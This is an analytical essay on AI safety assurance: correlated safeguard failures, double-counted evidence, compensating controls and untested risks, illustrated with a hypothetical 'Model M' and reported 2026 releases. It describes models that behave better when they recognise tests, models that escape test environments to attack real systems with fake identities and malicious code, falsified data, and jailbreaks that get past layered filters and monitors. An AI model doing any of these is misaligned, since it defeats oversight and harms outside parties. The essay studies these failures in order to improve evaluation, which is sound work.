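At a β of 10%, adding a fourth safeguard hardly changes the result, while cutting β to 1% reduces misses by about four-fifths. The developer should therefore usually look for the shared cause of failure before adding another safeguard. For a language model, the shared cause could be a jailbreak that disguises a harmful request well enough to get past the model, the filter and the monitor.

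The model is crude, because some causes defeat only two safeguards out of three. The larger difficulty is estimating β. Nuclear engineers can use records of pumps and valves that failed together, but an AI developer would have to take the attacks that beat one safeguard and run them against all the others.

### Two lines of argument for one claim

The same problem arises when a safety case supports a claim with two separate arguments. In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Littlewood and Wright modelled a simple case with one argument from testing a system and another from verifying its design. In a plausible example, adding the second argument cut the remaining doubt by two-thirds. But they found that a second argument could reduce confidence in the claim even when all its evidence was favourable. They took no position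 on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems.

This could easily happen with Model M if the tests also count small, harmless slips. Suppose a sound model completes a suite without a slip 80% of the time, a flawed model that recognizes the suite always does, and a flawed model that doesn't recognize it does so only 10% of the time. As before, the chance of a flaw starts at 20%, and half of the flawed models recognize the tests. The first spotless suite lowers the chance of a flaw to about 15%, but the second raises it to 16% and the third to almost 20%. It rises because a flawed model that recognizes the tests is more likely than a sound model to produce a spotless record.

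A developer can check for this kind of dependence by asking which arguments a single mistake would weaken. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the details of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Undetected evaluation awareness would directly weaken the fourth reason, and probably the first as well if Anthropic judged earlier models by similar tests. It would weaken the third less. Together, the four reasons therefore support Anthropic's conclusion more strongly than one would, but probably less strongly than four independent reasons would. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its case, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

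### Language models share their mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models to grade tests, monitor other models and summarize evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using two public leaderboards with 349 and 71 models and a set of 20 models that rated résumés. Agreement was substantial, especially between models with shared characteristics. But on one leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection.

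More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing a weak judge with a better one could make a panel less diverse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reported a similar trend and found that AI judges favored models whose mistakes resembled their own. A developer that uses one of its own models to grade another could therefore get high scores on every dimension partly because the two share mistakes.

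Voting does not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. Eckhardt and Lee's model explains this. When more than half of all models get a question wrong in the same way, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

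Alignment techniques may also share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared how a sample of these techniques could fail, and recommended that researchers prefer techniques whose failures are unlikely to coincide with those of the leading ones. Their analysis is theoretical and exploratory, so developers can use it to choose which overlaps to check, but not to estimate β.

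### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Model M's developer asks a language model to read all the evaluation reports and estimate the chance of a flaw. If several reports draw on the same test data, it may count that data several times. There is a formula for the simple case in which errors are normally distributed with equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ. The value of k sources, measured in independent sources, is

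k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of them can be worth more than two.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested how four language models combine reports that depend on one another. In each of 2,976 small puzzles, two sources sent three reports each about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how strongly the reports from one source depended on one another, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability exactly.

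| Correlation between reports from one source | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Odds in favor, starting from even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6.4 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 1.9 to 1 |

A common remedy is to instruct the model to count each source once. This is correct for copies, but it discards information in the other three rows. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 puzzles, and it moved their answers further from the correct probability. GPT-6 Luna's answers matched the rule in only 165 of the 744, yet they improved. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. Developers should therefore test whether an instruction makes a model's estimates more accurate, as well as whether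 the model obeys it.

Several bad results can also come from one source. The four break-ins that Anthropic found all occurred in tests built by one evaluation partner. In each, the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the model access. The incidents are good evidence of how Claude models behave in that situation, but weaker evidence of how often they would break into systems in other settings. Anthropic still raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

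### Evaluation awareness in current models

The 50% chance of recognition in the Model M example is invented, but current models often consider whether they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic's narrower measure, which counts only transcripts where awareness shaped a choice, gave 43% for Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier models, which cheema also quotes, were 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The 50% in the calculation stands for the chance that a flawed model passes because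 it recognized the tests, so neither the 96% nor the 43% can replace it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that placed models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line describing it as a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. At those rates, Fable 5.2 would have a 48% chance of completing ten independent runs without cheating if the line were included, and a less than 2% chance if it were not. The experiment used only one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The line also stated outright that the model was in a test, whereas in real tests the model usually has to guess.

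Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, described similar results from experiments that directly changed models' awareness of being evaluated. Removing this awareness increased covert harmful behavior, and adding awareness reduced it.

This makes improved test results hard to interpret. After Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems during AISI's tests, newer Claude models behaved better in similar conditions. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of testing. If both explanations predict the same good results, more of those results won't show which explanation is correct.

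Models sometimes behave badly even when they suspect they are being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The paper recommends treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. A developer should therefore give clean results less weight if the model may have suspected a test, but should not discount failures as much.

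Evaluation awareness could also defeat a test and a safeguard together. Model M's monitor is supposed to catch violations that the tests failed to predict, but a model that can tell when it is being tested may also be able to tell when it is being monitored. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than they expected. Because the same awareness could cause both failures, the developer cannot calculate the chance of both by simply multiplying the chance that the tests miss a flaw by the chance that the monitor misses a violation.

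### Finding and reducing dependence

The most reliable way to make two tests less dependent is to use a different method for each. A fourth suite of simulated tasks would share most of the weaknesses of the first three, while examining the model's internal workings would share fewer. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they know they are being tested, and argues for giving evaluators access to models' internal workings. Testers can also make tests harder for the model to recognise, and AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments for this purpose.

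A different team helps only if it has different information and ideas. Knight and Leveson's students worked at two universities and still made the same mistakes. METR relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher when it found that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1. An error in Anthropic's account could therefore have affected both organisations' conclusions. A reviewer who can inspect the raw results is less exposed to such errors.

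Developers can also change the underlying model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. Choosing a monitor from another company should remove some shared weaknesses, though Kim and colleagues' results show that it won't remove them all. The same caution applies to software. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with N-version programming again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce. If one model writes all the versions, they may share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

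Different safeguards can become more alike if the developer improves them all against the same collection of attacks. Each safeguard then catches more attacks, but those missing from the collection may get past all of them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for versions of a program, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make them less diverse. Holding back a separate set of attacks for each safeguard would reduce the problem.

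To measure dependence, a developer can plant known flaws. Suppose Model M's developer trains 64 variants of the model, each with a different flaw, and runs all three suites on them. If each suite misses 16 flaws and the misses are independent, about one flaw should escape all three. If ten escape instead, a flawed model has about a 16% chance of passing all three suites, and Model M's chance of having a flaw after passing them is 3.8%, not the 0.4% expected under independence. AISI used planted flaws in an auditing game, published in December 2025, to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging. This method measures dependence only for the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.

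Finally, the developer can compare test results with real use. Suppose a monitor checks 300 tasks that Model M does in ordinary work inside the company and finds no serious violations. A flawed model that behaved well only in tests would commit one on about 1.4% of these tasks, and the monitor catches 82% of violations, so it would find none in such a model's work only about 3% of the time. The chance of a flaw would fall from 11% to about 0.4%, whereas three more clean test suites would leave it at 11%. But the developer has to use a possibly flawed model to get this evidence, and the calculation fails if the model behaves in closely watched internal work as it does in tests.

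## Making up for a failed result with other safeguards

Model M's developer can repair the monitor, but that takes time, and meanwhile someone will probably argue that the model's other strengths make up for the monitor's failure. The minimum rule as applied so far doesn't allow this, because the developer compares each score with its own threshold, whereas averaging lets almost any strength offset the failure. A developer can keep the minimum rule strict and still give credit for other safeguards by applying it to the residual risk on each harm pathway instead of to each test score.

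### One limit for each pathway

Suppose Rₖ is the residual risk on pathway k, and Tₖ is the most risk the developer will tolerate there. The developer approves the model only if Rₖ ≤ Tₖ on every pathway, which is the same as requiring

max(R₁/T₁, R₂/T₂, …, Rₙ/Tₙ) ≤ 1.

Safeguards on one pathway often act in parallel, so a strong one can cover for a weak one in the calculation of Rₖ. For example, a developer might expect 2,000 attempts a year to get help with online fraud. The refusals and filter from the earlier example together let 2% through, so 40 succeed. If the limit is 50, this pathway passes, even though the filter stops only 80% of what reaches it and would have failed a separate requirement to stop 90%. But if the model also deletes customers' data 60 times a year, against a limit of 50, the developer can't release it, however few fraud attempts succeed.

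Restricted access can offset a dangerous capability, because misuse requires both a capable model and a malicious user who can reach it. Good reliability can't make up for a weak monitor, because it doesn't stop the violations the monitor misses. Reliability may make the model more useful, which matters when the developer weighs benefits against risks, but it doesn't reduce the residual risk.

One objection is that expected harms add up across pathways. If a case of fraud and a deletion do equal damage, cutting successful frauds from 40 to 20 more than makes up for ten deletions above the limit. This is reasonable if the developer can measure both harms in the same unit and cares only about the total. It could then lower the limit on fraud and raise the limit on deletions, preferably before it sees the results. But few developers have a unit that covers both a stolen password and a pathogen,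 and even with one, the trade requires an actual reduction in harm on another pathway.

### When a safeguard counts as a layer

Chemical engineers have a strict test for giving credit to a safeguard. They use layer-of-protection analysis, a method that the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, set out in a 2001 book. They take one accident at a time, such as a reactor bursting after its cooling fails, and multiply the frequency of the initial fault by the chance that each safeguard fails when the plant needs it:

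accident frequency = fault frequency × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Suppose the cooling fails once in ten years, a relief valve sticks one time in 100, and operators miss an alarm one time in ten. The reactor then bursts about once in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates only one burst in 100,000 years, it needs another safeguard that fails at most one time in ten.

Engineers include a safeguard in this calculation only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective safeguard can prevent the accident by itself and in time, and engineers normally expect it to fail no more than one time in ten. An independent one still works after the initial fault and the failure of any other safeguard. An auditable one lets someone check, through tests or records, that it performs as claimed. If the cooling failed because of a faulty temperature sensor, and the alarm relies on the same sensor, engineers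 leave the alarm out and the estimate rises to one burst in 1,000 years.

### Substitutes and deadlines

PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, includes a formal process for replacing a requirement. A company with a documented technical or business reason for not meeting one can propose a compensating control, which is a safeguard that an assessor accepts in its place. Under version 4.0.1 of the standard, the control must

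- meet the intent and rigor of the original requirement;
- defend against the same risk about as well;
- go beyond what the rest of the standard already requires;
- deal with any new risk that the substitution creates;
- cover the requirement now and in the future, since it can't excuse a task the company failed to do in the past.

The company has to write all this down, and an assessor reviews it every year. In an example from PCI DSS, a company that sends administrators' passwords unencrypted can't compensate by requiring complex passwords or locking accounts after failed guesses. The standard already requires those measures, and they don't stop someone from intercepting a password and using it.

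An airline's minimum equipment list names the items that may be out of order when an aircraft departs, the conditions for flying without each one, and the deadline for repairing it. For instance, an airliner with a broken weather radar can often still fly, but not where the crew should expect thunderstorms. The regulator approves the list, which can be stricter than the master list for that type of aircraft but not looser. Any item that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list has to work.

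In the American system, the airline must repair a category B item within 3 days, a category C item within 10 and a category D item within 120, not counting the day someone found the fault. Each category A item has its own limit. The airline must also consider how faults interact, because an aircraft may be safe without one item only if another is working.

An AI developer can combine these tests into a single rule for when to accept an offset for a failed result. The offset must act on the same pathway, bring the residual risk within the limit, and not share a cause of failure with the other safeguards on that pathway. It must also go beyond what the developer already requires, and someone must be able to check it. If the developer accepts the offset, the exception needs an end date.

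### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced this kind of decision with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026. It had warned earlier that the model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, and two days before the release it confirmed that the model had reached it. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

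OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a lab test in which the model broke into a widely used browser. This took 29 hours on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours on the official release. The security company Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took the more cautious view of these results and rated the model Critical.

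No safeguard could change that rating, because Astra has the same skills no matter who uses it. OpenAI argued instead that its safeguards made two risks low enough, the risk that a malicious user exploits the model's skills and the risk that the model takes a harmful action nobody authorized. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened both sets of safeguards. The delays included a two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face incident.

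### Astra's safeguards against misuse

OpenAI's main figure for misuse comes from its cyber jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests covered the model alone, without the filters used in production. The comparison favors Astra because attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, although half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training data.

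The share of harmful requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of about 4.8. But Astra is also more dangerous when misused. If a successful attacker could do more than 4.8 times as much harm with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, and nothing else had changed, the residual risk would have risen. An improvement over the previous model therefore doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

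A safeguard that fails 8.5% of the time would just qualify as a protective layer in a chemical plant, though the 95% interval for that rate runs up to 11.6%. Unlike a chemical plant's safeguards, however, this one faces attackers who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Closing accounts reduces this risk. If OpenAI had a one-in-five chance of closing the account after each refused attempt, an attacker with a single account would have only about a 32% chance of ever getting through.

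OpenAI also uses classifiers to detect harmful content, reviews suspicious accounts, and reserves advanced cyber functions for vetted users. A small group of testers got access to these functions first, and wider access was to follow through a program called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 92% of tasks with Daybreak Blue and 2.4% without it when the tasks involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration of a security flaw). These tasks represent legitimate defensive work, so the 2.4% doesn't measure how well the restriction holds when someone disguises an attack.

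These layers partly depend on each other. Daybreak Blue gives vetted users a more permissive setup of the same model, and for everyone else OpenAI relies on its misuse monitor to block work such as chaining several exploits together. A jailbreak that got past both the refusals and the monitor could give an unvetted user the restricted functions. Account reviews might miss that user too, because they begin with what the monitor flags. For biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers so that they are less likely to fail together, but it doesn't describe doing this for cybersecurity.

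The most useful evidence comes from attacks on the whole system. Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks, with feedback on which safeguard had blocked each attempt, and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that made the model help develop exploits, and added protections against them. These safeguards act on the right pathway, and outsiders have checked them. But a cautious reviewer would count refusals, the monitor, account reviews and restricted access as perhaps two layers of protection rather than four.

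Safeguards that make up for a failed result also have to keep up with changes in access. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reported the November launch of an Astra model for vulnerability research. Each time a developer opens restricted functions to more people, it removes part of the protection that justified the original release, so it needs to recalculate the residual risk.

### Astra's own actions

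OpenAI's case is weaker on the other pathway, where a high refusal rate for malicious requests doesn't help. Its main evidence is that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in alignment tests. In one test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting target besides the assigned one. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target 55% of the time, and Astra never did. In simulated coding work at OpenAI, a monitor flagged serious misbehavior by Astra in 34 of 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate is still about 630 flags per million tasks, and OpenAI's framework sets no numerical limit for it.

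OpenAI also added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs of misalignment and can pause or end a task. The monitor runs while the model works and doesn't approve each step in advance, so harmful actions can occur before it intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges. It also can't automatically pause some requests made through OpenAI's API. By the chemical engineers' test, the monitor is not an effective layer against any harm that happens faster than it can respond.

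OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and said it deployed the model anyway because its alignment results were better. Those results concern the same pathway, so they could validly offset the loss of monitorability if they were reliable. But they were already part of the case for release, and they could be misleading if the model recognized that it was being tested.

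Two outside evaluators gave reasons for caution. One of them, Apollo Research, had three days to test Astra. It found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way.

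AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model sometimes attacked open-source software projects outside the test, in some cases using fake identities and malicious code. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Clear written limits therefore look like an extra safeguard that is easy to add. But they work only if the model follows them, so they would probably fail in the same situations as its alignment training. AISI also cautioned that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and that it was unclear how much this affected its actions.

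OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which goes further than this evidence allows. The system card compares Astra's alignment only with that of OpenAI's earlier models. Ryan Greenblatt, the critic of safety cases, guessed that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but called the evidence dubious, because a model could get the same scores by learning which kinds of cheating get caught. OpenAI responds that it built several of the tests after it finished training Astra, and that it designed no training tasks aimed at the test with the planted target. This makes it less likely that Astra had learned to pass these particular tests, but Astra could still have recognized that it was being tested.

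Collins (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra*, reported that cybersecurity experts also questioned whether OpenAI had properly tested the model's new "recurrent depth" reasoning.

The published evidence supports a reasonable case that OpenAI had offset the risk of misuse, but a much weaker case that it had offset the risk of unauthorized actions. With a separate limit for each pathway, whether the release was justified depends on the weaker case.

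### Two possible offsets for Model M

At a violation rate of 1%, Model M's monitor would miss 1,800 violations per million tasks, compared with 1,000 for a monitor that met the requirement. To make up the difference, another safeguard would have to prevent at least 800 of the 1,800 missed violations, or 44%. Suppose the developer is considering two options, improving the model's refusals or releasing the model only to vetted users.

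Better refusals sound relevant because they also concern bad behavior. But refusals stop harmful requests, while Model M could commit a violation during an innocent task, such as deleting files to finish a job sooner. Suppose the developer halves the number of harmful requests that get past the refusals, and a share s of violations begins with such requests. The monitor would then miss

1,800 × (1 − s/2)

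violations per million tasks. This is below 1,000 only if s is at least 89%. The developer has no evidence for such a figure, since its tests found no violations at all. It also already requires strong misuse safeguards, so improved refusals would only partly count as going beyond existing requirements. The developer should reject this offset.

Releasing the model only to vetted users keeps strangers from reaching it at all, so unlike the restriction on Astra's cyber functions, it doesn't require the developer to recognize disguised requests. But if Model M is misaligned, vetting users won't lower its rate of violations per task, because it will commit them for honest customers too.

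Limiting the release to vetted users does reduce the number of tasks. If they account for 100,000 tasks out of every million in a general release, the monitor misses 180 violations instead of 1,800, well below the developer's limit of 1,000. This makes up for the failed result if the limit is on total harm, but not if it is on the risk to each customer. Total harm would still exceed the limit if each violation did more than about 5.6 times as much damage as in a general release, which is possible if vetted users are companies that give the model access to important systems.

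The developer can also reduce the rate by requiring vetted customers to have a person approve every irreversible action. To measure how much this helps, the developer should test reviewers on the planted violations that the monitor missed, because those may be unusually hard to spot. Suppose the developer planted 500 violations, of which the monitor missed 90, and reviewers catch 54 of those 90, or 60%. The 95% interval is about 50% to 70%, all of which is above the necessary 44%. The developer should mix these cases in with plenty of ordinary work, because reviewers who expect a violation on every screen will be more alert than usual.

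| Proposed offset | Missed violations per million tasks | Main weakness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better refusals | Still about 1,800 if most violations begin with innocent tasks | Acts mainly on another pathway | Reject |
| Vetted users only | 1,800, but on a tenth as many tasks | Each customer faces the same risk | Accept only if the limit is on total harm |
| Vetted users, with human approval | 720, also on a tenth as many tasks | Reviewers may become careless | Accept temporarily |

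Human approval also gives some protection if the alignment tests were misleading. If Model M recognized that it was being tested and actually commits violations on 1.4% of tasks, the monitor alone would miss 2,520 violations per million tasks. Adding human reviewers would reduce that to about 1,008, which is just over the limit.

The developer should publish an end date for this exception, perhaps 60 days after the restricted release begins. By then the monitor has to catch 90% of a new set of planted violations, or the vetted users lose access. They should lose access sooner if audits show that reviewers are approving actions without reading them, because the developer accepted that review in place of an adequate monitor.

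## Risks that no test measured

Human approval might bring Model M's missed violations within the limit, but the limit covers only risks that the developer thought to measure. Suppose some customers will run several copies of Model M as a team, and nobody has tested how it behaves that way. The model then has a sixth score, s₆, which nobody knows, and

min(s₁, …, s₅, s₆) ≤ min(s₁, …, s₅).

Adding a dimension can lower the minimum score but never raise it. So even if the five measured scores are accurate, the lowest of them is only an upper limit on the model's lowest true score. If the developer repaired the monitor and raised its score to 0.70, the measured minimum would be 0.70, but the true minimum could be anything from 0 to 0.70. This limit becomes less informative as more dimensions go untested.

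### How each rule treats a missing result

The minimum rule leaves out a missing result unless the developer has decided in advance how to handle it. Model M would therefore pass if its monitor were repaired, regardless of the value of s₆.

With the monitor as it is, the five known scores average 0.83. Leaving a dimension out of an average has the same effect as giving it the mean score of the rest, so omitting s₆ treats it as 0.83. If s₆ were really 0.20, the average of all six would be 0.725, below the developer's threshold of 0.75. Any s₆ below 0.35 would change the verdict.

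In a Bayesian calculation, an untested flaw keeps its prior probability. Three clean suites reduced the chance of an alignment flaw in Model M to 0.4%. If the developer thinks there is also a 5% chance of a separate flaw that appears only in teams, the suites don't change that 5%, and the chance of at least one flaw is about 5.4%. That is too high to release the model if the loss from a flaw would be fifty times the benefit of release. But a developer that never considers team flaws implicitly gives them a probability of zero.

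A safety case at least addresses the possibility of a missed risk, because its author must defend the claim that the list of harm pathways is complete. But an author who hasn't thought of teams can still make that claim in good faith, and a reviewer who hasn't thought of them either will accept it.

### Why developers miss the worst dimensions

Filling a gap with the average is not reasonable, because developers don't choose at random which dimensions to test. They test what they know how to test. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Doing so would have required building more hard tasks, so METR relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

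Effort also moves towards whatever gets a score. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not attention to detail. Let t₁ be the effort the builder puts into the details and t₂ the effort put into finishing on time. The owner pays

αx + β,

where x is a noisy measure of t₂, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed wage. The builder's cost depends only on t₁ + t₂, and the job is worthless to the owner if t₁ is zero.

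If α is positive, the builder earns a bonus for time spent on punctuality but not for time spent on detail, although both take the same effort. The builder therefore spends no time on detail (t₁ = 0), and the job is worthless. If α is zero, the builder is still willing to do some work and doesn't mind how to divide it, so the owner can ask for both. The owner therefore does best to offer no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

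This extreme result depends on the two activities competing for the same effort. If working on one makes the other easier, a bonus can help both. But in general, the harder it is to measure the work that competes with raising test scores, the weaker the case for a developer to reward staff for those scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Similarly, a developer could have a separate team look for untested risks and not judge that team by test scores.

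Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 fits this pattern. One had extra alignment training, including impossible tasks on which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The other did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. At the time, nobody was closely tracking "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task. Anthropic later compared Mythos 5 with a variant that had more alignment training. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the variant averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning and Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic now calls leaving out the training a mistake and blames imperfect information.

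### Optimizing an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a related result for AI systems whose objective includes only some of the attributes people value. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. If the system improves its objective as far as it can and settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one in the objective, and score higher, so it would not have settled there.

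Their example is a system that recommends content. People value four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four, but the system's objective includes only the first two. No attribute can fall below zero, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 on each of the first two attributes and 7 on each of the others.

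| Stage | Each attribute in the objective | Each omitted attribute | Score on the objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score on the objective keeps rising, while the true value rises at first and then falls below its starting point. The true value can fall without limit if the attributes the objective omits can fall far enough and no feasible gain elsewhere can offset an unlimited loss in one of them.

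When a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes its tests, the test results act as the objective. The comparison is loose, because developers stop well short of perfect scores, and improving the qualities they test doesn't always make untested ones worse. For example, biased reasoning generally decreased across Anthropic's production models before the company was tracking it closely, probably because of other changes in training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that people can do better by updating the objective over time, which is a reason to keep revising the set of tests.

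### Break-ins that earlier tests did not predict

Incidents at two companies in 2026 suggest how large an untested weakness can be. In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. The model then got into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 copied a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

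Anthropic audits the alignment of all its models, but it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. It built one after the incidents. In simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated tester tries to provoke bad behavior in this exercise. Even so, a result near 82% would have been hard to ignore before release. Anthropic thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.

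The second company was OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, in July, models in internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents that were supposed to work alone shared discoveries and divided up the work. OpenAI had no test for models' tendency to compromise infrastructure until after the incident. It already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but according to Fortune (2026), the company didn't find out until a week after the breach.

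An OpenAI team had seen part of the problem in late May, when it observed an agent exchanging messages and gaining internet access that it shouldn't have had. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not realize how significant the messages were. A developer can therefore have evidence of a risk that never reaches the people who decide.

### A tested model in an untested system

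OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make a general argument from differences like this. They write deployed behavior as

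B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model, S is the software and instructions around it, and C is the setting, including its users and oversight. Testing M alone can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference. For example, one medical service might pass on a model's first answer about a drug interaction, while another makes the same model ask about the patient's history and allergies before it answers.

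An audit of 16 benchmarks against eight properties that matter in use found that none scored whether a model helps users check its answers. Only one gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the model reaches its answers. The eight properties come largely from research on human-computer interaction, so a different list would have revealed different gaps.

The study also compared three models in four setups, using 180 transcripts. One setup instructed the model to help users verify its answers. This raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for helping users verify answers from 0.42 to 2.00, on a scale from 0 to 2, but GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.33, and Llama 4 Scout's was highest when it ran as a plain chatbot. With only about 15 transcripts for each pairing of model and setup, the study could have missed small effects. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that instructions that work on one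 model will work on another.

One objection is that model-level tests cost little to run and let outsiders compare companies, while every deployment is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues would keep those tests but have developers state which deployed configurations the evidence supports. For Model M, the statement might be "a single copy, with the monitor on, for vetted users".

Running several copies of a model together also changes the system. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both,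 so the agents had to decide how to balance the two goals.

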